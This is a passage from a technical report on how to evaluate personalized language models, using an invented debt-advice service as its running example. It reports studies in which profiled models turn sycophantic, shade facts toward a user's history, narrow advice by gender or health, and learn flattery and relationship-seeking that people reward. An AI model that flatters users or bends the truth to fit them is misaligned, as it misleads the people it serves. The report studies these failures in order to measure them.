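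In the 2026 results, PAL's gap between known and new users has almost vanished, and LoRe's score has fallen 8 points, to below the pooled model's. The descriptions of the two set-ups are too similar to show why. The fall is larger than the difference between the best and worst methods in Cai and colleagues' comparison, so a single published figure for new users deserves little trust until someone else reproduces it. The rerun also shows that equal scores for known and new users are not evidence of successful adaptation, because a pooled model treats everyone alike and has no gap either.

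Some datasets do not allow this kind of test. *Rethinking Personalized Generation* (2026) notes that in two common benchmarks, LaMP and LaMP-QA, every prompt belongs to a different user, who has a history but no preference labels. For a third dataset, in which users recur, the paper uses up to eight earlier interactions per person for adaptation and a separate one for scoring. However, the "preferred" answer in each adaptation pair is picked automatically, as the one whose wording overlaps more with a reference text for that user, and the final score measures the same overlap.

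*P-GenRM* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) replaces people with models in its test on new users. Six language models answer questions from LaMP-QA, and three models, two of them among the six, score the answers against each user's requirements. Each reward model then ranks the six from three of a user's past interactions, and its ranking is compared with the one those scores produce. P-GenRM reached an average rank correlation of 0.638, against 0.619 for the next best. With only six items to rank, the correlation in each subject area can change only in steps of about 0.057, so P-GenRM's lead amounts to one step in one of the three areas. That is very weak evidence that the method suits new people better.

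### Disagreement, adaptation and safety

Personalization can only help where people disagree, so a test's result depends heavily on who is in the dataset. Dong and colleagues measured disagreement in three datasets before comparing eight methods on them.

| Dataset | Users | Pairs with any disagreement | Pairs where at least 30% dissent | Each user's agreement with the majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
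| P-SOUPS | 6 simulated users | 100% | 98% | 51–59% |
| Reddit TL;DR | 5 people | 49% | 27% | 81–87% |
| Personal-LLM | 8 reward models | 87% | 16% | 33–93% |

Differences between methods reached 36% where users strongly disagreed. On TL;DR, where people judge summaries of Reddit posts, all but one of the methods performed about equally. Majority opinion already matches each of these five people more than four times in five, which leaves little for personalization to add. The large differences come from artificial users, and those in P-SOUPS were designed to have opposite preferences. An evaluator who wants to know whether a method can personalize at all might start with such users, but the size of the gain there is weak evidence of how much real users would benefit.

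Training a separate reward model for each user was a strong baseline. The best method, which learns common and individual preferences together, improved on it by up to 6%. Neither approach can handle a new user without further training, so Dong and colleagues ran a separate test in which new users in Personal-LLM supplied 30, 100 or 300 pairs. Group preference optimization, which trains a small network to predict a user's next choices from earlier ones, performed nearly as well as a model trained on that user's full data. Using the reward model of the most similar existing user was barely better than using a pooled one.

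These new users were also reward models, and their choices were always consistent. Thirty pairs is also a lot to ask of a person. Zhang and colleagues needed fewer on Chatbot Arena, where P-GenRM's accuracy rose from 60% with one past choice per user to 73% with three, and a fourth did not raise it further.

Dong and colleagues also tested how personalization affected abilities that the users' labels do not measure. They took a reward model that already did well on safety and reasoning, fine-tuned it to individual users, and tested it on RewardBench, a general benchmark for reward models. On the two artificial datasets, it became better at predicting preferences, but its safety and reasoning scores fell by up to 20%. On TL;DR, those scores hardly changed. Dong and colleagues call the loss a "personalization tax". Since the comparison is with the model before fine-tuning, some of the loss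 may come from fine-tuning on narrow data rather than from personalization itself. A developer who looked only at the held-out labels would have seen the improvement but not the loss.

### Uncertainty by person

One of the eight users in Personal-LLM agrees with the majority only 33% of the time, and the pooled model does poorly for this user but well on average. An average over all labels can hide poor performance for such people, especially if they supplied few labels. Cai and colleagues average within each person first, which gives everyone equal weight.

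The margin of error should also treat the person as the unit. Labels from one client tend to be easy or hard to predict together, so forty labels from one client contain less information about the clientele than one label from each of forty clients. If aᵢ is the share of client i's scoring labels that the assistant predicts, and s is now the standard deviation of these shares across n clients, then

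standard error = s / √n

Suppose the 74% came from 100 new clients, each of whom gave 10 labels for adaptation and 40 for scoring. Treating the 4,000 scoring labels as independent gives a standard error of √(0.74 × 0.26 / 4,000), or 0.7 points, and a 95% interval of about 73% to 75%. If the clients' individual scores have a standard deviation of 12 points, the correct standard error is 12/√100 = 1.2 points, and the interval is about 72% to 76%. Collecting ten times as many labels from the same clients would shrink the first interval to less than a third of its width but would barely change the second, which would narrow much only with more clients.

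The bootstrap does the same job without a formula and also works for more complicated scores:

1. Draw 100 clients at random from the 100, with replacement, so that some appear twice and others not at all.
2. Keep all the scoring labels of each client drawn, and recompute the score.
3. Repeat several thousand times and take the range that contains the middle 95% of the results.

To compare two assistants, the evaluator should compute the difference between their scores for each client and resample those differences. This removes the variation that comes from some clients being harder to predict for both assistants.

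Published error bars often don't measure how much a result would change with other people. Zhang and colleagues report standard errors over five runs of the model, which measure how much the result varies because of the model's own randomness. Cai and colleagues report the standard deviation over 20 divisions of the same 1,287 PRISM participants. This measures how much the result depends on which of them are in training, but is less informative about people outside that group.

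Low accuracy for the worst-scoring users may be due to chance rather than to the method serving them badly. On PRISM, Cai and colleagues' method predicts about 65% of choices overall but only 38% for the worst tenth of users. If every user's true accuracy were 65% and each had ten independent test pairs, the worst tenth would still average about 37%. An evaluator can check for this by using half of each person's scoring labels to find the worst tenth and the other half to score them.

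## Comparison models, swapped profiles and random preferences

A personalized model can beat the generic model it started from without fitting anyone in particular. Its training may have taught it to write clearer or longer answers, which nearly every client would like. The debt-advice service could then get the same benefit by giving all its clients one model, with no profiles to store. The evaluator therefore needs comparisons that separate general answer quality from fit to the person.

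### A pooled model trained on the same labels

The personalized model has an extra advantage over the generic one, because it has learned from thousands of human judgements as well as from knowing who made them. A pooled model, trained on the same labels without names, separates these effects:

personalized − generic = (pooled − generic) + (personalized − pooled)

The gap between the pooled and generic models shows how much the labels help without names attached, and the gap between the personalized and pooled models shows how much the names add.

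Kirk and colleagues trained the pooled and personalized models from the same version of Llama on the same PRISM ratings. The pooled model used ordinary DPO. The personalized model used a weighted sum of two DPO terms, one with the user's own ten tokens and the other with generic tokens not tied to any user. When PRISM participants returned to compare the models, the pooled model had most of the personalized model's advantage over the generic model.

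A pooled model can still capture some differences between people. Kirk and colleagues point out that people's preferences partly follow from what they ask about, and a pooled model can learn that. If clients who ask about bailiffs tend to want short, urgent answers, the pooled model can give them without any information about the client. The comparison therefore measures what the service gains from knowing about the client in addition to the question, which is what it needs to know when deciding whether to keep profiles.

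The comparison is fair only if developers try as many settings for one model as for the other. Even then, it does not measure bias that both models learn from the same labels.

### Matching for length

Writing longer responses is the easiest way for a model to please everyone. In the experiment by Kirk and colleagues, opening responses averaged 355 characters for the two fine-tuned models, 306 for the generic model and 262 for a model personalized through its prompt. Length predicted participants' choices strongly enough that the 49-character gap between the fine-tuned and generic models would multiply a fine-tuned model's odds of being chosen by about 1.25.

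Adjusting for length sharply reduced the pooled model's advantage over the generic model, but the personalized model kept a significant advantage on every measure. The prompted model had seemed worse than the generic one, mainly because its responses were short. After the adjustment, its deficit in choices and rankings was no longer significant.

Statistical adjustment assumes that the effect of length has a simple form. The evaluator can avoid this assumption by generating several answers from each model and comparing those of similar length. But some clients want short answers, and a model that has learned this should get credit for it. A reasonable compromise is to match the models' average lengths across all clients and let length vary from client to client. A model can then write less for clients who prefer short answers but can't win by writing more for everyone.

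### Swapping profiles

Another control keeps the model fixed and gives it someone else's profile. If the answers are just as good, the model was not using anything specific to the person. If they get worse, the reason may not be that they fit the person less well, as Romanova, Kiselev and colleagues (2026) show in *Not Your Diary, Just Your Topic*.

The researchers used a task with right answers, sorting news articles into 15 categories. They kept the language model frozen and trained small added modules to compress six of a user's past articles into eight vectors for the model to use. They then replaced the user's history in several ways.

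| History supplied | Accuracy | Shortfall from own history (points) |
|---|---|---|
| User's own | 79.4% | – |
| Artificial, matched on categories and text | 78.4% | 0.9 |
| Artificial, matched on text | 78.2% | 1.2 |
| None, in a model trained without histories | 77.1% | 2.3 |
| Most similar users paired up | 75.8% | 3.6 |
| None, in the model trained with histories | 74.5% | 4.8 |
| Random user's | 69.2% | 10.1 |

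Randomly swapping a user's history for an artificial one, made up of articles from several other users, lowered performance by 10.1 points. Most of that drop comes from the harm done by a misleading history, since a model with the user's own history does only 2.3 points better than a model that never had one. Hiding the history also exaggerates its value, because the model has learned to depend on having one.

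The model relied heavily on topic. When Romanova and colleagues supplied only the six category labels, with no article text, the gap between a user's own labels and a random user's was still 8.7 points.

The advantage over a similar user's history also depended on whether the user was in the training data. It was 3.2 points for users in the training data and 0.65 points for new users (95% interval −1.1 to 2.2). A random swap still lowered scores for new users by 7.9 points. An evaluator who ran only the random swap would have reported a large personal effect for new users, even though the comparison with a similar user showed little or none.

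In another experiment, the researchers trained the model with each user's history replaced by that of a similar user, always the same one. The model reached 78.9% with these substitutes, nearly as good as with the right histories, but only 76.1% when given the users' real ones. The history may have worked partly as an identifier that let the model recognize a user whose habits it had already learned. On four other tasks, the model did about as well with a random history, or none, as with the user's own. The sizes of these effects may therefore not carry over to other systems, but relying on a random swap is probably risky there too.

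*Less Is Personal* (2026) uses a similar series of controls, from replacing single records with other people's records on the same content to swapping whole profiles. It cautions that even the closest replacements do not identify a causal effect of the user's identity, because two people with similar records can differ in other ways.

For the debt assistant, a random swap might give a homeowner with mortgage arrears the profile of a client with payday loans. The answers would get worse because they were about the wrong debts. A better swap would use a client with similar debts and arrears, so that the remaining differences were closer to personal taste and circumstances. The service should also use clients who were not in the training data to test a model trained without profiles.

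People can judge swapped profiles directly. In *Biases in LLM-Generated Musical Taste Profiles for Recommendation* (2025), users rated written descriptions of their own musical taste alongside descriptions of random tastes. They rated their own higher, but the margin also depended on which language model had written the description. Even a clear margin would show only that people recognize themselves in a profile, not that the profile improves recommendations.

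### The crossover test

Education researchers have long argued about a similar question. Many teachers believe that students have learning styles, and that a "visual learner", for example, learns more from pictures. Pashler, McDaniel and colleagues (2008), in *Learning Styles*, set out what an experiment must do to support this:

1. Divide learners into at least two groups by learning style.
2. Within each group, assign learners at random to one of at least two teaching methods.
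3. Give everyone the same test.
4. Show that the method that works best for one group is different from the method that works best for another.

The result in step 4 is a crossover, which can occur even if one group is more able and outscores the other under both methods. If the same method is best for everyone, there is no need to customize, even when one group gains more from it than the other.

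In their review, Pashler and colleagues found plenty of evidence that people have fairly stable preferences about how to study, but they stress that this does not show whether teaching to those preferences works. They found only one study, by Sternberg and colleagues in 1999, that arguably showed a crossover. Its result was based on 112 of the original 324 students, used heavily processed scores, and excluded outliers for unspecified reasons. Better-designed studies contradicted the idea that matching teaching to preferences helps. Massa and Mayer gave students an electronics lesson with help screens in either words or diagrams, and tried nearly 20 ways of sorting visual from verbal learners. Students did no better with the kind of help that matched their preference. The reviewers concluded that there was no adequate case for using learning styles in schools, but noted that many versions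 of the theory had never been properly tested.

More recent evidence supports the theory slightly more. Clinton-Lisell and Litzinger (2024), in *Is it really a neuromyth?*, combined 21 studies with 1,712 participants and found that matched teaching had an average advantage of about 0.3 standard deviations. However, only 11 of 42 outcome measures (26%) showed a crossover, in which at least two groups did better with their matched version, however small the advantage. If matching had no effect, two groups would both do better with their matched version 25% of the time by chance. Most of the studies with a crossover also failed to meet the review's quality standards.

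The test applies directly to personalized models. Suppose the invented debt-advice service also has a model fit to students who ask for help with money. The service randomly assigns people from both groups to one of the two models and scores everyone out of 100 on the same outcome.

| | Debt clients' model | Students' model | Own-model advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debt clients | 68 | 60 | +8 |
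| Students | 71 | 66 | −5 |

The debt clients' model is better for both groups, so there is no crossover. An evaluator who looked only at averages could easily miss this. If the groups are the same size, people average 67 with their own group's model and 65.5 with the other group's, which looks like a 1.5-point benefit from personalization. But giving everyone the debt clients' model would produce an average of 69.5.

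Unless it is due to chance, that 1.5 points is a real fit between models and groups, but the difference in general quality is much larger. The debt clients' model is better by 8 points with one group and 5 with the other, an average of 6.5, so students are currently better off with the debt clients' model than with their own. If the service improved the students' model by 6.5 points for everyone, there would be a crossover, with each group doing 1.5 points better with its own model.

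A crossover takes more data to establish than an ordinary difference, since both own-model advantages must be clearly above zero. If the study has an 80% chance of detecting each one, it has only a 64% chance of detecting both. If the service used people's ratings as the outcome, a crossover could also arise because each model had learned to flatter its own group. Even with a crossover, a pooled model could still beat both models because it has more labels to learn from, so the service should include one in the experiment.

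With 200 individual profiles instead of two groups, trying every profile on every client would be impractical, so the service can give each client's profile to exactly one other client. Each profile is then used once with its owner and once with another client, so a profile that improves answers for everyone raises both averages equally. The difference between the averages measures how well the profiles fit their owners, although it can't show which clients benefit. Romanova and colleagues used this one-to-one arrangement for both their random and similar swaps.

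### Preferences drawn at random

An LLM judge makes these controls harder to interpret because it may reward answers that merely sound personal. Spohn, Girrbach and Akata (2026) demonstrate this in *APM* with 100 prompts. They told a model to write as if it knew the user well but gave it no information about any user. The judge's average score for personalization rose from 1.90 to 8.89 out of 10, although its rating of the answers' overall quality fell. Giving the judge a description of a particular person to check the answers against helped, but the instruction still more than doubled the score.

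Their benchmark, Arbitrary Preference Mapping, removes the reward for this kind of pretence by making up the users' preferences at random:

1. Ten user attributes describe how a person writes, such as enthusiastic, anxious or verbose. In the standard version, each simulated user has one of them, either as the trait (+1) or as its opposite (−1), and zeros for the rest. These numbers form a vector a.
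2. A language model rewrites two ordinary prompts in that user's manner. The rewritten prompts are the user's history.
3. Ten response principles describe how an answer can be written, such as persuasive, casual or gentle.
4. A random matrix C turns attributes into preferences, p = Ca. In one run, enthusiastic users may want persuasive answers. In the next, they may want answers that avoid being gentle.
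5. A judge scores how strongly a response y shows each principle j, written J_j(y). The reward is the sum of these scores weighted by the user's preferences, r = Σ p_j J_j(y).

The personalization methods have access to the principles but not to the attributes or the matrix. They are trained on the scores of 4,000 simulated users and tested on 1,000 others. The whole procedure is run with ten different matrices.

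The proof that pretence earns nothing is short. Let y₀ be the response of a model that ignores the user's history. Its expected reward, summed over every attribute i and principle j, is

E[r] = Σ E[C_ji · a_i · J_j(y₀)] = Σ E[C_ji] · E[a_i · J_j(y₀)] = 0

The expectation splits in two because C is drawn independently of the user, the prompt and the response. Each term is zero, whatever the judge's bias, because every entry of C is zero on average. For instance, if a judge gives every answer 9 out of 10 for persuasiveness, a user who wants persuasion contributes +9 and a user who wants to avoid it contributes −9. Random signs make the two equally likely, so they average to zero.

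The proof does not automatically cover a pooled model trained on the simulated users' scores, because those scores depend on C. Such a model should also average zero if each trait is as common as its opposite and the test question contains no information about the user, because the users' likes and dislikes cancel out.

Spohn and colleagues report how many users each method wins for every one it loses against an unpersonalized model, leaving out ties.

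| Method | Qwen-3.5-27B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| No personalization | 1.04 | 1.01 |
| Examples from similar users | 1.17 | 0.99 |
| Summaries of similar users' preferences | 1.16 | 0.98 |
| Learned user vector | – | 1.00 |
| Routing | 1.79 | 1.40 |
| Routing, told the true preference | 2.88 | 1.64 |

Routing uses a classifier to guess the user's strongest preference from the history, then adds an instruction such as "be persuasive" to the prompt. On Qwen, it won 64% of the comparisons that weren't ties. Knowing the true preference would have raised this to 74%, so the classifier's wrong guesses were a large part of the problem. The ratio of wins to losses rose from 1.52 with one prompt of history per user to 2.21 with four. Even the true preference did not guarantee a win, partly because a short factual answer leaves little room for style.

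The main limit of the benchmark is that the preferences are invented. A good score shows that a method can infer what a user will reward, but because the users aren't real, it can't show that anyone benefits. The random matrix also removes associations that may be real. If anxious people do tend to want gentle answers, a model that assumes so could serve them well but would get no credit here. The debt-advice service could use a test like this to choose a method that learns from few examples, but it still wouldn't know whether its clients' preferences were worth learning.

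### Checks on qualities nobody labelled

Preference labels also fail to reveal damage other than the "personalization tax" that Dong and colleagues found. In experiments by Spohn and colleagues, routing changed only the style of Qwen's answers but lowered accuracy by about 10 points on TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common falsehoods. *When Personalization Misleads* (Sun, Zhan and colleagues, 2026) describes a more direct failure, in which personalized models answer factual questions in line with the user's history rather than the truth.

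*Evaluating the Hidden Costs of Personalization in Large Language Models* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models for such damage. Each model answered the same questions with no information about the user, with a profile, with records of earlier conversations, and with both. Adding a profile lowered accuracy by up to 4.3% on questions about mathematics, common sense and general knowledge, whose answers do not depend on who is asking.

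Profiles also narrowed the advice. For each question, the researchers listed the options that models suggested to 50 invented people and marked which would be useful to each person. GPT-5.4 mentioned 87% of the useful options when it had no profile and 34% when it had one. This measure penalizes short answers, even well-chosen ones. In one published example, all 13 options count as useful to every person shown. The pattern of omissions is harder to excuse. On a question about earning extra income, women heard more about selling crafts and less about higher-level careers, and people in poor health heard less about well-paid work such as consulting. Debt clients might well ask that question, and they could not mark an answer down for omitting an option they had never heard of.

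The largest changes were in sycophancy. The profiles included opinions, such as a dislike of a school of philosophy, and the models were asked to assess a thinker from that school. A judge scored how well each answer kept the balance of a general answer, and GPT-5.4's score fell from 76 to 10 out of 100 when it had the profile. Reversing the opinion in the profile reversed the slant of 94.8% of responses.

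A comparison with a swapped profile could miss this harm. Wang and colleagues took 1,000 questions that had drawn sycophantic answers and tried each with 20 profiles. For 57.8% of the questions, at least three quarters of the profiles produced sycophancy. A stranger's profile would often cause as much sycophancy as the user's own, so swapping them would show no difference, and only a comparison with no profile would reveal the harm.

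Most of these measurements depend on an LLM judge. Six annotators agreed with it 84–90% of the time, but they were checking its scores and reasons rather than scoring from scratch, which makes agreement more likely. The earlier conversations were invented and deliberately contained nothing that would help to answer the question. The study was therefore well suited to finding harm but could not have found much benefit. Newer versions have since replaced the commercial models it tested, so its design is likely to stay useful longer than its results.

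Evaluators should score each answer for both accuracy and fit. In *Benchmarking and Improving LLM Robustness for Personalized Generation*, Okite, Deng and colleagues count a model as robust only if its responses are both factually accurate and aligned with the user's preferences. Separate averages may not show how often an answer is both. If 90% of answers are accurate and 80% suit the user, the share that do both could be from 70% to 80%.

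The debt-advice service can run this kind of check before any client sees the assistant. Its advisers would write questions with settled answers, such as whether a bailiff may enter a home when the client is out. They would put each question to the assistant with no profile, with a client's profile and with a similar client's profile. The answers may differ in tone but should all give the same legal position.

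## Asking people to judge, blind, the model fit to them

Held-out labels record what clients thought of answers that already existed. They can't show what clients think of the answers the personalized assistant writes for them. To find that out, the debt-advice service has to bring its clients back and let them use the assistant:

1. Wait long enough after the original ratings for passing moods to fade.
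2. Invite back the clients whose ratings trained the assistant, and have them ask new questions.
3. Show each client answers from the personalized, pooled and generic models side by side, in random order and without saying which is which.
4. Collect several kinds of judgement, such as a choice, a ranking and a rating, and record what clients do as well as what they say.
5. At the end, ask clients to guess which model was theirs.

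If the guesses are no better than chance, knowing which model was which cannot have influenced the ratings much. Correct guesses are harder to interpret, because clients may recognize their own model by how well it suits them.

### Why the models need to be unlabelled

People's ratings move toward what they expect. In *Is seeing believing?*, Cosley, Lam and colleagues (2003) tested how seeing a recommender system's predicted rating affects the rating a user gives. Users tended to rate toward the prediction whether or not it was accurate, although they could detect systems that manipulated the predictions. If the debt assistant displayed "95% match" above an answer, clients' ratings would partly reflect that number, and the service might then train on ratings that its own display had raised.

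Rudder (2014), in *We Experiment On Human Beings!*, describes an experiment in which the dating site OkCupid showed some users false compatibility scores. The outcome was whether a first message grew into a conversation of at least four messages. CNNMoney's *OkCupid set up bad dates in 'an experiment'* (2014) gives the rates:

| | Users saw a 30% match | Users saw a 90% match |
|---|---|---|
| Real match of 30% | 10% | 17% |
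| Real match of 90% | 16% | 20% |

Someone who looked only at pairs shown their true scores would find a 10-point gap and might attribute all of it to compatibility. Real compatibility accounted for only 3 to 6 points, depending on which score users saw, and the displayed score accounted for the rest. Four messages are also weak evidence that two people suit each other, since users may have kept writing because the site told them to expect a good match.

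Just calling something personalized can have a similar effect. Sandra, Olson and colleagues (2023), in *Presenting a sham treatment as personalised increases the placebo effect*, applied painful heat to the forearms of 85 healthy adults and gave them a machine with no therapeutic effect. Everyone first took sham genetic and skin tests. The experimenter told one group that the results would help tailor the machine to them, and adjusted its dials as they watched. The experimenter told the other group that the tests only checked their eligibility. The first group reported slightly more pain relief (a difference of 0.20 standardized units, 95% interval 0.04 to 0.36).

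*The Placebo Effect of Artificial Intelligence in Human-Computer Interaction* (Kosch, Welsch and colleagues, 2022) reports two experiments in which people were told that an AI would watch them through their webcam and choose word puzzles of the right difficulty. The AI did not exist. In the second experiment, 100 people solved puzzles both with and without this supposed help. They rated their own performance higher when they thought they had help, but their error rate did not change significantly. Ratings therefore need blinding most, and a label such as "your personal assistant" could be enough to bias them.

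### PRISM-X

Kirk and colleagues ran a blind test of this kind with 530 of the original 1,500 PRISM participants, about two years after they had supplied their labels. The returning participants came from 52 countries and spent an average of 52 minutes on the experiment. The share who used language models every day had risen from 5% to 32%, but when participants reread their own earlier descriptions of how an AI should behave, 92% agreed that these still represented their preferences.

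Each participant had four rounds of conversation: one on any subject, one on something important to them, one on a controversial subject, and one on their emotional wellbeing. The last subject was not in the training data. In each round, they wrote an opening message, saw responses from four models side by side, and chose the one they liked most. After talking to all four models for at least two minutes, they ranked the models, rated them from 0 to 100, and said what they would pay for a weekly subscription to each. The researchers gave the models names such as "Model A", reassigned the names every round, and randomized the models' positions on the screen.

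Three of the models were the 8-billion-parameter generic Llama, the pooled model and the personalized model. The fourth was a prompted model, which received information about the participant in words. The researchers randomly assigned each participant a prompted model with either 8 or 70 billion parameters, and a prompt containing either demographics alone or demographics and a written profile.

| Model | Share of first-response choices | Odds of ranking first, relative to generic | Rating, relative to generic | Weekly bid, relative to generic |
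|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personalized | 31.8% | 1.70 | +5.8 | +$0.43 |
| Pooled | 28.5% | 1.60 | +4.3 | +$0.33 |
| Generic | 22.0% | 1 | 0 | $0 |
| Prompted | 17.7% | 0.80 | −3.6 | −$0.22 |

Both fine-tuned models clearly beat the generic one, and the advantage held on all four subjects. The gap between the personalized and pooled models was much smaller. After correction for multiple comparisons, it was significant for ratings (1.5 points out of 100) but not for first choices, rankings or bids. From the full rankings, Kirk and colleagues estimate that a participant would place the personalized model above the pooled one 51% of the time, with a 95% interval of 49% to 53%.

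The small gap seems more likely to come from a shortage of labels than from a lack of disagreement among participants. PRISM has only about 46 ratings per person, and *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024), which introduced the original data, says the dataset deliberately targets controversial and value-laden subjects. Kirk and colleagues also suggest that participants may have returned to the same subjects as before, which would have helped the pooled model.

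The personalized model is designed to run with generic tokens for unknown users. Running it with generic tokens for the returning participants would have isolated the value of their own tokens, because the rest of the model would have stayed the same. The comparison with the pooled model can't isolate that value, because the two models had different training objectives.

A small service could not detect a gap of this size. If all 200 debt-advice clients came back and each compared the personalized and pooled assistants four times, the service would have 800 comparisons. Even if these were independent, the 95% interval would extend about 3.5 points on either side of the result, so the service could not tell a true win rate of 51% from a tie. The test would still be worth running, because it could show that the personal part of the assistant makes no large difference to clients' judgements.

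Technical failures can also distort a comparison this close. About 7% of the conversations had one, and a failure on the first response lowered a model's rating by about 56 points. The pooled model failed more often than the others, so correcting for failures reduced the personalized model's lead over it from 4.0 points to 1.5.

The poor result for prompting is weak evidence about prompting in general, because Kirk and colleagues used small models and did not optimize the prompts. They expect prompting to work better with frontier models. The prompted model's short responses also explain much of its poor result. Oddly, participants rated the larger prompted model about 6 points lower than the smaller one.

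Participants also judged how personalized each model felt, and their answers had little to do with what information the models had about them. The pooled model, which had no information about the participant, scored 5.5 points above the generic model, nearly as much as the personalized model's 7.0. The prompted model, which had a description of the participant, scored 3.9 points below the generic one. In the first round of choices, participants chose the same response as the one they liked most and the one that felt most personalized in 79% of cases, so they may have judged personalization by how much they liked the response overall. *Personalised Recommendations in Mental Health Apps* (2021) found that users perceived random recommendations of popular activities as personalized when the app presented them that way. Feeling understood by a model is therefore not reliable evidence that the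 model has learned about someone.

Most participants (71%) felt able to tell the models apart, but the personalized and pooled models scored similarly, which suggests that participants mostly didn't know which one had learned from their ratings.

### How far the measures agree

Willingness to pay is meant to be a more serious measure than a rating, because a careless answer could cost money. Kirk and colleagues used a standard method that makes honest bidding the best strategy. They told participants that they would pick one assistant at random and that anyone who had bid at least its cost price would get a subscription at that price, rather than at their bid. Bidding too little therefore risked missing a good deal, and bidding too much risked overpaying. However, the researchers could not provide the subscriptions, so the bids were hypothetical.

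The highest-rated model also got the highest bid 72% of the time, the best agreement between any two measures. The behavioural measures were which model participants wrote to first after seeing the opening responses and how much they wrote to each. These agreed with the ratings and bids much less often, about 30–39% of the time, compared with 25% for random picks from four models. The personalized model did slightly better than the generic one on the behavioural measures, with 1.14 times the odds of getting the next message and about 13 more characters per conversation. The pooled model did not differ significantly from the generic one.

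The low agreement doesn't show that people's ratings were wrong. Participants were told to talk to every model, which left little room for their preferences to affect their behaviour, and someone may write more to a model because its replies missed their point. Ratings can also miss effects on behaviour. In *Annie, Are You Okay?* (2026), personalization based on the user's context changed people's decisions and made them feel more influenced by the AI, but had no detected effect on their ratings of response quality or trust. If the debt assistant steered clients toward a different repayment plan, their ratings might not show it.

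Agreement among ratings, rankings and bids is weaker support than it appears, because all three come from the same person in the same sitting. A mistaken impression will raise all of them.

### What participants rewarded

To find out why people preferred the fine-tuned models, Kirk and colleagues had GPT-5.4 score the conversations from 1 to 10 on several traits, including relationship-seeking, which means acting as a friend rather than a tool, for instance by claiming shared experiences. The table shows how much fine-tuning changed each trait and how strongly the trait predicted ratings when the others were held constant. The last column is the product of the two, which roughly estimates how much each trait contributed to the fine-tuned models' higher ratings.

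| Trait | Change with fine-tuning | Associated change in rating | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specificity | +0.46 | 4.88 per point | 2.2 |
| Length | +297 characters | 0.64 per 100 characters | 1.9 |
| Sycophancy | +0.50 | 2.25 per point | 1.1 |
| Relationship-seeking | +0.63 | 1.11 per point | 0.7 |

The products add up to about 6 points, close to the 7 points by which the two fine-tuned models outscored the other two on average. Sycophancy and relationship-seeking together account for almost a third of those 6 points. These contributions are based on associations, so they might change if an experiment varied one trait at a time. A fifth trait, willingness to express opinions, fell slightly with fine-tuning and did not predict ratings.

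The researchers who collected the original PRISM labels tried to limit the influence of length by telling the models to stay under 50 words, but the models trained on those labels still learned to write more than the generic model.

After the adjustment for length described earlier, the personalized model's odds of being the first choice fell from 1.46 to 1.14 times those of the generic model. The pooled model's fell from 1.31 to 1.02, leaving it almost no advantage. In final rankings, the odds fell to 1.19 for both, so the personalized model no longer led the pooled one. In ratings, the personalized model's advantage fell to 3.3 points and the pooled model's to 2.5.

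The adjusted first choices are the most trustworthy of these results because participants made them before the conversations diverged. A long conversation may result from liking the model, so adjusting for its length could remove some of the real preference. The personalized model's remaining advantage in first choices was only just significant, with a 95% interval of 1.00 to 1.29. That advantage may still reflect a taste for sycophancy, or another taste that makes people rate an answer above its real value, because adjusting for length does not remove such tastes.

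### Why a delay doesn't reveal shared bias

PRISM-X tested its models two years after the training labels were collected, but participants in both studies judged responses in the same session in which they read them, so their ratings could not reflect a response's later effects. People who consistently like flattery could have rated it highly both times. Blinding doesn't prevent this, since people can enjoy flattery without knowing which model wrote it. Kirk and colleagues warn that sycophancy and relationship-seeking may harm users later, but their experiment did not follow participants long enough to find out.

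If the debt-advice clients come back six months later with the same bias toward reassurance, most will again choose the reassuring answer in a blind test, which would show only that they still like what the assistant learned to give them. Some may have learned to prefer frankness after missing payments in the meantime, but those with the worst experiences may also be the least likely to return.

### A simulated copy of the experiment

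Bringing hundreds of people back is expensive, so developers often replace them with simulated users. Kirk and colleagues tested this by having GPT-4o play each participant, using the participant's demographics, values and stated wishes for AI. In one version, the simulated user read the real participant's four conversations and then ranked the models. In the other, it ranked the models after holding its own conversations on the same general subject.

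The researchers estimated each model's probability of coming first, once from the human rankings and once from the simulated ones. The two sets of estimates had a correlation of 0.99 when simulated users read the human conversations and 0.98 when they held their own. But each correlation rests on only four pairs of numbers, one for each model. The version with the higher correlation also wrongly put the pooled model ahead of the personalized one, and that comparison is the most important one for evaluating personalization.

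To see how well the simulation matched individuals, the researchers used Kendall's tau, which compares two rankings one pair of items at a time. Four models make six pairs. If C is the number of pairs that both rankings put in the same order and D is the number they put in opposite orders, then

tau = (C − D) / 6

Kendall's tau is 1 for identical rankings, −1 for reversed rankings, and 0 on average for random ones. If a participant ranks the models A, B, C, D and the simulated user ranks them A, C, B, D, they agree on five of the six pairs and disagree only on B and C, so tau is (5 − 1)/6, or about 0.67. Without ties, the share of pairs in the same order is (1 + tau)/2. Kirk and colleagues set a ceiling by comparing each participant's ranking with the order implied by that participant's own ratings.

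| Compared with the participant's ranking | Average tau | Pairs in the same order | Same favourite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participant's own ratings | 0.57 | 79% | 68.8% |
| Simulated user, reading the human conversations | 0.22 | 61% | 40.1% |
| Simulated user, holding its own conversations | 0.11 | 56% | 32.3% |
| Random ranking | 0 | 50% | 25% |

Based on the estimated win rates for each pair of models, a program that ignored the participant and always ranked the models by overall popularity would get about 59% of pairs right, for a tau of about 0.18. That is better than the simulated users who held their own conversations and almost as good as those who read the human ones. The detailed descriptions of participants therefore added little or nothing beyond knowing which models are generally popular.

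Both results can be true because the errors in individual simulated rankings point in different directions and largely cancel when averaged over the 1,855 rounds that the researchers compared. Even a slight lean toward the models that people generally like remains after averaging.

Simulated users who held their own conversations favored whichever model was listed first. They ranked the first-listed model best 45% of the time and the last-listed one 7% of the time, while people ranked each position best between 23% and 29% of the time. This bias made individual rankings much less accurate but hardly affected the averages, because the order was random and each model was listed first equally often. With a fixed order, the bias could have decided which model won.

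The simulated users also rewarded longer and more sycophantic responses, much as the participants did, so the two groups' agreement about the best model isn't evidence that it serves people well.

The simulated conversations also differed from the real ones. Simulated users favoured general policy debates such as universal basic income, while subjects such as abortion and UK immigration came up only with people. Simulated users were also more polished and much more sycophantic toward the models, scoring 3.4 out of 10 against 1.2 for people. When a person became more sycophantic, the model tended to do the same in its next response, and then so did the person, but models became less sycophantic when a simulated user became more so. A developer who tested only on these simulated users could miss a model's tendency to escalate flattery with real ones. GPT-4o is now an old model and the role-play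 instructions were simple, so better simulations may come closer to real conversations.

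## LLM judges and simulated users as stand-ins

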